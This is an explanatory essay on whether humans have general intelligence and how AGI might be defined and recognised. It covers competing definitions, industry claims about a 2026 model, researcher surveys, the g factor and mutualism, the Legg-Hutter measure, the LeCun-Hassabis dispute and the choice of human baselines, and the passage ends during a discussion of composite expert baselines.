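# Do humans have general intelligence that computers lack, and what would show that this has changed?

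## The claim and the dispute over it

General intelligence is competence, or an ability to learn, across many kinds of mental task. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that humans have general intelligence and that computers, so far, lack it. A machine that had it at roughly the human level would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about how many kinds of task "general" has to cover and which humans set the level. They also disagree about whether computers still lack general intelligence. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that people may one day look back on the company's newest model as the first AGI.

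Forecasters rely on both parts of the claim, that humans have general intelligence and that computers lack it. Anyone who predicts when machines will become generally intelligent assumes that they are not yet. And if people are generally intelligent, then general intelligence is possible in a physical thing, and forecasters can use human abilities as the standard for machines to reach.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, and the median date, if it happens, was 2050. A panellist who believed that AGI already existed could only estimate when enough of the others would agree. So if computers already have general intelligence,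 a date like 2050 is at best a guess about when opinion will shift, or when some machine will meet a strict definition.

### Narrow and general systems

A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can do nothing else. A chess program can beat the world champion but cannot play draughts. Both are narrow systems because they can do only one kind of task, however much better than people they are at it.

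A large language model is harder to classify. It is a neural network, a program with billions of numbers that engineers adjust by running vast amounts of text, and now often images and sound, through it. It produces answers, computer code and actions. The same model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and write a chess program. A person can do most of that with training, and can also cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

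How good a system is and how general it is are separate matters, as George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out. The calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate and yet general. For Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that settles the question: AGI arrived with the language models, and he and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so in an essay in 2023. His reasoning starts from the way engineers train these models, on the single task of predicting the next word of a text. That sounds as narrow as chess. But a system cannot predict words well without grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so the training yields something to which a user can put an open-ended range of requests. (Humans differ here. Brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave the ability to do mathematics or play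 chess.)

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not think today's models should be called "general". He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason better, whereas current models take in the whole internet. Bach objects to how the models learn, while Agüera y Arcas is impressed by how much they can do, so they could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about whether to call them general.

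Arguments about particular systems also use terms from testing. The *model* is the trained network. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, and it can change a result a great deal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman had in mind, scored 62.7% on one puzzle benchmark with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a special adapter. Anyone who calls a score "human-level" needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect only recall.

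In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want examiners to keep test items private for that reason. They also want to test the whole system, including the harness, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that this is awkward. It is a little like concluding that picking up a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

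### Four meanings of one term

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, report that Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, for a book by Ben Goertzel that appeared in 2007. In that book, an AGI would have some self-understanding and self-control, and would learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition is mostly about matching people and standing in for them, while Goertzel's is mostly about learning, and the two ideas have been in tension ever since.

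Goertzel's circle was small and unfashionable, and did not think human ability was special. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. Companies have since taken over the term AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a machine far above human ability, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), there is still no agreed definition, and little prospect of one while so many proposed definitions come from companies that sell the models and tie them to features of their own products.

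Most uses of the term come down to one of four ideas.

| What people mean by AGI | What a machine would have to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Success in all environments | Reach its goals in every kind of situation, or on average over all possible ones | Whether any real system, people included, comes close |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Master unfamiliar tasks from little experience | How much earlier knowledge to allow |
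| The range of human mental abilities | Match people in perception, memory, reasoning, social understanding and the rest | Which people, and whether one weak ability is enough to fail |
| Doing most paid work | Outperform people at most of what employers pay for | Whether physical work counts, and how much "most" is |

Mainly theorists use success in all environments as the standard for general intelligence, and it plays little part in the public dispute. Bach's objection is based on efficient learning. Burnell and colleagues use the range of human abilities, which they divide into ten faculties. OpenAI's charter uses paid work, defining AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

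In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's wording. She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She has a point, because under the charter's definition a shift in the labour market could turn a machine into an AGI without any change in the machine.

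The standards differ widely even within one row of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute also defines AGI by paid work, but it requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A model that met this standard in 199 desk occupations and missed it in one would fail the institute's test because of the word "every", though it might well pass OpenAI's, which uses the word "most".

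### Who says what in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he defined AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. This is about as demanding as a definition based on range of abilities can be. Hassabis thought that one or two breakthroughs might be missing, and listed learning from a few examples, continuous learning and long-term memory among the gaps. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further, saying that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, because they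 cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Davos audience to expect "Nobel-level" research from models in several fields within two years. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI, and has compared how well the company's model Claude codes with how well its best engineers do. Some academics agree that computers now have general intelligence, among them Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues in a comment in *Nature*.

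In the spring Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would be jagged, meaning very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder, but good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had by then told an interviewer that AGI was already here. He set a low standard, which was that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

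OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and a few days later Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined AGI or gave a test or threshold for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it builds explicit symbolic models of the puzzles it solves, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. But he denied that success on puzzles proved AGI, wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was more critical of Huang's announcement. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares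 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus said that it came with "no evidence and no definitions" and that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria on his own list. Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does have one, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Walsh and Brockman may not disagree about what Astra can do. Brockman allows an AGI to have uneven abilities and Walsh does not, so a model that fills in spreadsheets at superhuman speed but fails a child's puzzle would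 fit both their views.

Others would rather drop the question. Johnson thinks no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which seems inconsistent with the company president's announcement.

Demis Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair, put AGI two to three years off in an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported. In December 2025 he was still saying it could be five to ten years away. His standard remains high, and very few people would meet it. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is whether an AI with only the knowledge of 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Free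 Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives the cutoff as 1911 and the discovery as general relativity.

### What surveys of researchers add

Most of these speakers have a company, a product or a reputation at stake, so the views of wider groups are also worth considering. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. TechSpot reported that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers. According to The Decoder, the panel found that the systems of the time struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for particular events.

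Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun against the company leaders. The result supports him only on the point that scaling is probably not enough. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within three years through a different approach. The respondents also answered well before OpenAI built Astra.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave 2042 as the median year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in 2023. When the latest survey asked when every occupation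 could be automated, the median was 2098. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and adds that experts have no verifiable track record on AGI.

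A related forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a small check on its predictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The panel's median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast. One result on one measure cannot show that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, but it is a reason to lean earlier. The panel was itself far from certain, giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it comes before 2100.

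In the newest survey, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly whether AGI exists or when they expect it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of those polled, in the first days of October 2026, think AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, while 3.9% think it impossible. Yet 52.4% say that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore think both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. Evidently some researchers expect breakthroughs to come quickly, which is one more reason not to treat the AAAI result as a forecast of delay.

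The sample is small, and Cybernews defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't first trained for. This definition probably explains much of the gap between the fifth of these researchers who see AGI today and the expert panel's median estimate of 2050.

### The order of judgement

Anyone judging the claim should first ask whether humans have general intelligence at all. If they have only a bundle of special skills, there is no general ability to measure machines against. The next step is to choose which people to compare with, because the same system can be judged differently against the median adult, the 90th-percentile professional and Einstein. The judge must then decide what behaviour can prove, and whether to test mental range, learning or paid work. The scores of the systems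 of 2026 are worth reading only after these choices, because someone who looks at them first can reach either answer about Astra by choosing the people and tests afterwards. The last step is to decide from the scores, taking account of harnesses and contamination, whether the transition from machines without general intelligence to machines with it has happened, is under way or still lies ahead.

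## Whether humans are generally intelligent

### What the g factor measures

The best-known evidence that people have a general intelligence comes from mental tests. It goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at continuing number series and fitting shapes together, though the tasks look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

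Spearman also noticed that the correlations were often fairly weak. As *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* describes, he therefore split each score into a part reflecting a general ability, which he called g, and a part reflecting an ability specific to that test.

Psychologists use factor analysis to find g in a set of test scores. Suppose many people take three tests. Vocabulary correlates with number series at 0.56 and with shapes at 0.48, and number series correlates with shapes at 0.42. (A correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.) If the tests are related only because each depends partly on one hidden quantity, called a factor, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their "loadings". A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for shapes fit all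 the figures, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores (the variance) that the factor explains. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, analysed 97 sets of scores from 52,340 people. The first round of analysis found a single factor in 71 of the sets. In 23 of the other 26, it found several factors, but these correlated well enough for a second round to yield a single factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, about as much as in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and one factor again stood out.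 The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautions that the general factor found in each country need not be the same one, though a shared factor is the obvious explanation.

The correlations are among the best-established findings in psychology, but their cause is still disputed and may not be a general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2017) describes a rival explanation called mutualism, which uses mathematics from ecology to model abilities as helping one another grow, as some species do. For example, knowing more words helps a child follow more explanations, and reasoning well helps the child work out what new words mean.

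A version with two abilities shows how this produces correlations. Let c₁ and c₂ be the levels that the abilities would reach without help, and m the strength of the help. Growth stops when

x₁ = c₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = c₂ + m·x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the adult levels. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are completely unrelated across people and vary equally. The adult levels will still correlate, at 2m/(1 + m²), which is about 0.38 if m is 0.2. With dozens of abilities that help one another, factor analysis would find a g factor in people who had no general ability to begin with.

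There is some direct evidence for mutualism. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both effects. The other accounts the researchers tested, including the theory of a single g factor, do not, and they fitted the data less well. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies cover only two abilities, so they don't show that mutualism explains the whole positive manifold.

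Process overlap theory explains the correlations between test scores by the mental processes that the tests share. Each test uses several processes, some of which handle only words or only shapes, while others, mostly for controlling attention, are used in nearly every test. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes the shared processes as a bottleneck, so a person who is easily distracted may do badly on a puzzle about shapes even with excellent spatial ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* says that, on this theory, g is a composite of several broad abilities and does not correspond to any general mental ability. The evidence for the particular processes is mixed. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in tasks that require people to suppress a response,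 switch between rules or clear something from memory. They found that factors reflecting general processing speed were moderately related to reasoning scores, which isn't quite what the theory predicts.

Which explanation is right matters less for the question of AGI, because g describes differences between people. In a population of identical geniuses, each able to do everything that any human has ever done, everyone would get the same scores, so there would be no differences to correlate and no g factor. Creatures that could do only three simple things would have a very strong g factor if those that were good at one were always good at the others. A g factor therefore doesn't show how many kinds of task a species can do. Test-makers also leave out tasks that everyone fails. If an intelligence test included repeating a million random digits after one hearing, everyone would score zero on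 that task and the g factor would not change.

*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold* notes that the positive manifold also appears in some other animals. This suggests that abilities can be positively correlated without language or schooling. Anyone who takes g as proof of the kind of general intelligence that AGI is supposed to have must accept that those animals have it too.

### Success in every environment

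A definition of general intelligence based on what a mind can do, rather than on how minds differ, needs a set of tasks. Theorists who require success in all environments choose the largest possible set. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this definition as a formula.

They define an agent as anything that acts, and its environment as whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A cleverer player keeps count and changes the guess if the coins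 turn out to be biased. Because the agent can judge from the reward how well it is doing, nobody needs to explain the goal in words, and the same set-up works for a person, a dog or a program.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is

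Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in each.

A toy example with two environments shows how the weights work. One has a complexity of 3 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/8, and the other has a complexity of 5 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/32. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one, while agent B's expected rewards are 0.5 and 1.0.

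| | Simple environment (weight 0.125) | Complex environment (weight 0.03125) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 | 0.2 × 0.03125 = 0.00625 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 | 1.0 × 0.03125 = 0.03125 | 0.094 |

Agent A has the higher score, although B has the better unweighted average (0.75 against 0.55) and performs perfectly in the harder environment. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else, scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program gets some reward in a great many simple environments.

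They prefer simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. One polynomial fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, an answer that would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

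A more damaging objection comes from Hutter himself. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, technically, on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. But the weights are powers of two, so even ten extra bits cut a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case, suppose another machine needs 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second. Agent A now scores 0.053 and agent B 0.141, so B counts as more intelligent.

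Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible. The machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which any departure from that behaviour means zero reward for ever. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed some years before the score existed, always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the top score when measured with the same reference machine it uses, but can come close to the lowest when measured with a different one. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". They agreed that their machines are unnatural, but knew of no successful way to say which machines are natural.

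So nobody can say what a human being would score. K also isn't computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not do especially well, because much of the brain deals with information from the human sense organs, which makes it "quite specialised". They wondered whether some learning algorithms would score as high.

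A low score might not matter much. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth, as people do, perform better here.

### Whether humans are specialists

Yann LeCun thinks humans are too far from universal to be called generally intelligent. In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his group at Meta avoided the term AGI for this reason. He dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast that December, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

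*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument that human intelligence is specialized. Evolution equipped people with the skills needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and handling objects. These skills feel easy but are very hard for engineers to reproduce, while chess feels hard but is easy for a computer. They argue that treating humans as the model of generality is circular, because "general" then just means "able to do what humans do".

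Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it, because ordinary chess programs beat him easily. This is weak evidence that people are specialists, since it shows only that people play chess less well than it can be played. Someone could be mediocre at ten thousand things and still be very general. Goldfeder and colleagues define "general" to require a high level of skill, and most of their disagreement with other researchers follows from that choice. They also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. But some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, so humans can echolocate too, just less well.

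LeCun gives a better example in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview clip. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its roughly one million fibres at random. All the information would still arrive, but points that are neighbours in the world would no longer be neighbours in the brain. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to others nearby, so LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. If he is right, human vision depends on an assumption about the world that is built into the brain. That is evidence about what people can learn, not only how well they learn it. However, it is a thought experiment, and the interviewer was more impressed by how much brains can adjust.

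In the same interview LeCun gives what he calls a quasi-mathematical demonstration, which is about the number of patterns that a brain could learn to recognise. To recognise a pattern is to answer yes or no to every possible input. With a single input that is either on or off, there are four possible rules: always yes, always no, yes when it is on, and yes when it is off. Two inputs have four combinations and so 16 rules. In general n inputs have 2^n combinations, and because the answer to each combination can be yes or no, there are 2^(2^n) rules. For a million nerve fibres the total is 2^(2^1,000,000). (LeCun says "two to the one million" in the interview, which is only the number of combinations, so his case is stronger than he made it sound.)

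A human brain can't follow most of the possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on 50 yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 2^50 combinations, or about 1.13 × 10^15, and each rule assigns an answer to every combination, so there are 2^(1.13 × 10^15) rules. Suppose that 10^15 bits are enough to describe a brain completely, including everything it has learned. Then there are at most 2^(10^15) different brains. Even if each followed a different rule, together they would cover less than one rule in 2^(10^14). Education doesn't help, because the same number of bits must still describe the brain afterwards. A brain with a thousand times the capacity would reach its limit at 60 inputs.

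The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every rule equally, and nearly all of the rules are noise. A typical rule has no description shorter than the complete list of its 10^15 answers, so a learner could only memorise it. Legg and Hutter's weights are partly meant to stop such cases from swamping the rest. LeCun replies that people may be calling things noise because they cannot perceive the order in them. He compares this with heat, where physicists know the temperature of a gas but not how each molecule is moving, and the motion could have a strong pattern that nobody can see. That may be so, but the number of possible rules is not evidence for it.

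Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a result by David Wolpert and William Macready that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a rule might give a yes-or-no answer for each of the four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs. A learner has seen the right answers for three combinations and must predict the fourth. Exactly two rules fit those three answers, and they disagree about the fourth. If all rules are equally likely, every method of guessing will be right half the time. A method does better than chance only when some rules are likelier than others and the method favours the likelier ones.

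The theorem does show that any successful learner is specialised to some extent. But in the world people live in, some rules hold far more often than others. Objects persist, for example, and what happened yesterday is a guide to tomorrow. A learner that relies on such regularities may do well at nearly everything it is ever likely to meet, which is consistent with the theorem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common. But learning to read helps with law, cooking and chemistry, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure.

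### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis replied on X within days that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are "extremely general". Elon Musk took Hassabis's side. Hassabis conceded the no-free-lunch point, since any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant a system whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can. On chess, he thought it amazing that people could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

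Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that people feel general because people cannot see their own blind spots.

The central argument on each side proves too much. LeCun's count applies to every finite machine, not just to brains. A computer with a billion times the capacity of a brain would still fail to cover most rules for 80 inputs. If this makes a brain specialised, then every finite machine is specialised too, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a pocket calculator. LeCun would probably accept that, since he wants to stop talking about general intelligence. But then the count doesn't support the more interesting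 claim that humans are narrower than a machine could be.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the same defect, because it also applies to a laptop. Given unlimited memory and time, a laptop can compute anything computable, but nobody thinks that this makes it generally intelligent, since somebody first has to write the right program. Hassabis does say "learning", which an ordinary laptop won't do by itself, but then the ability to learn is what makes a system general, and the appeal to Turing machines adds very little. "Enough time" can also be impractically long. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper could play chess as well as a program does by working through its steps by hand. If the program examines a hundred million positions a second and the person examines one, each second of the program's computation would take the person more than three years.

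Without these arguments, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues credit people with an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address, and Hassabis agrees that there is some specialisation. They disagree about how wide that range is, and Hassabis has the stronger argument. Humans did not evolve to read, prove theorems or fly aircraft, yet ordinary people learn to do these things with brains that have had little time to evolve for them. These skills may reuse a small set of older ones, such as recognising shapes and following a story, but it is odd to call an intelligence narrow if it can produce algebra and aviation from them.

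Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They prefer this concept because they think the existing definitions of AGI are either impossible to achieve, inconsistent in their use of "general" or impossible to assess.

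Measuring the speed of learning is a good idea, and it avoids an endless checklist of abilities. But their proposal is open to their own objections. They don't settle what counts as useful, so an examiner would still have to decide which new tasks to set. And a single system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be general by almost anyone's standard, including Hassabis's. They expect it would really be a collection of specialised parts, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. This is a view about how best to build such a system, and a system built that way could still deserve the name AGI.

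### Schooling, tools and other people

Hassabis's best examples are science and the 747, but no one person invented science or could build a 747. Very large numbers of people achieved these things over generations, with the help of writing and machines. The examples show that humanity has a wide range of abilities, but it takes a further argument to show that an individual human does.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that comparing an AI system with one person is a category error, because human intelligence is social and bodily and does not operate mainly in isolated individuals. They say that scientists depend on shared methods and institutions, that language took thousands of years to develop, and that groups can outperform even their most capable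 members if they are diverse and communicate well.

Much of human ability comes from what people learn from one another. An adult who has never been to school can't read or do long division, but has much the same brain as one who can. The studies of vocabulary and reasoning also support this, because people learn vocabulary from one another, and those who had more of it went on to gain more in reasoning. Tools extend human ability further. The complete list of answers for one rule with 50 inputs takes up about 141 terabytes, which is more than a brain of 10^15 bits could hold. The list would fit on a shelf of hard disks, though, and a person with the disks could look up any answer.

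Their conclusion about machines is harder to accept. Language models learn from text that the human collective wrote, as a student in a library does. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger reply that this text is narrow, since about 80% of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. That is a good reason to expect gaps in the models' knowledge. But any one person has access to a far smaller part of humanity's languages and cultures, and Rodriguez Louro and Rodger don't deny that individual people are intelligent.

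Their argument means that a fair comparison has to state what help each side gets. Comparing a model with a person who has colleagues, a notebook and the internet is different from comparing it with a person alone in an examination hall. Likewise, a model with a harness differs from a model without one.

### The sense in which people are general

No finite thing, including a person, is general in the sense of succeeding in all environments. A human's score on Legg and Hutter's weighted version of this standard is unknown and would depend on the choice of reference machine. People are general in the sense that they could compute anything computable with unlimited time and paper, but a laptop with unlimited time and memory is general in this sense too. The g factor is real, but it does not measure the range of tasks people can do.

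People are generally intelligent in one sense that a chess program is not. Given some teaching, time and tools, an ordinary person can learn, at least passably, a very wide range of tasks that neither they nor their ancestors had met before. Someone who has never seen chess or draughts can learn to play both in an afternoon, and can learn to bake bread the next day. This definition avoids the circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues criticize, as long as whoever sets the test picks tasks because they are new and varied, not because humans are good at them.

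Humans therefore have general intelligence if "general" means able to learn widely, but not if it means able to do everything. The first meaning is enough for the forecasters, who need only an example of a physical thing with broad abilities. In this sense, general intelligence is also a matter of degree. A dog that learns tricks has a little of it and a person has far more, and neither LeCun's nor Hassabis's arguments suggest that the human level is a natural limit.

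## Choosing the people to compare with

If the human level is not a natural limit, someone has to choose which humans set it. "Below human level" can mean worse than the average adult, a trained professional or the best living expert. It can also mean worse than an imaginary person who has the best human score on every task. Around 1990, the best chess programs beat almost everyone who played chess but still lost to the world champion, so people could truthfully call them either above or below human level.

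The word "human" can refer to different groups within one paper, even when each choice of group is defensible. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual games and puzzles, compares models with people on three benchmarks. On one, the human score is the median of the members of the public who finished each level. On another, it is the median of 106 people recruited online, and on the third, it is the average of 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

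The average adult is a sensible standard for tasks that everyone practises, such as following a conversation, and for tasks that nobody has practised, such as a newly invented game. It is a poor standard for anything that takes training. The average adult speaks no Hungarian, so even a phrasebook would translate it better. For trained skills, the natural comparison is with people who have the training. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, used a comparison group in which 74.4% had doctorates, and matched the questions to each person's field. The matching makes sense because a physicist isn't trained to predict how a cell culture will behave. But it means that the expert standard combines the performance of several people.

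### The composite human

A composite baseline takes the best human performance on each task, no matter who achieved it. *TasteVal* (2026) uses one to judge how well AI systems design experiments. At least two of 24 experienced researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

A baseline like this goes up when the examiners recruit more people, even if nobody gets better. If researchers' scores on a task are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one researcher picked at random will score 50 on average, the best of two will average 67, and the best of ten will average 91. With two or three people per task, the effect is fairly modest and the result is a reasonable stand-in for a good expert. It stops being a reasonable stand-in when a composite covers many fields, as these invented scores show.

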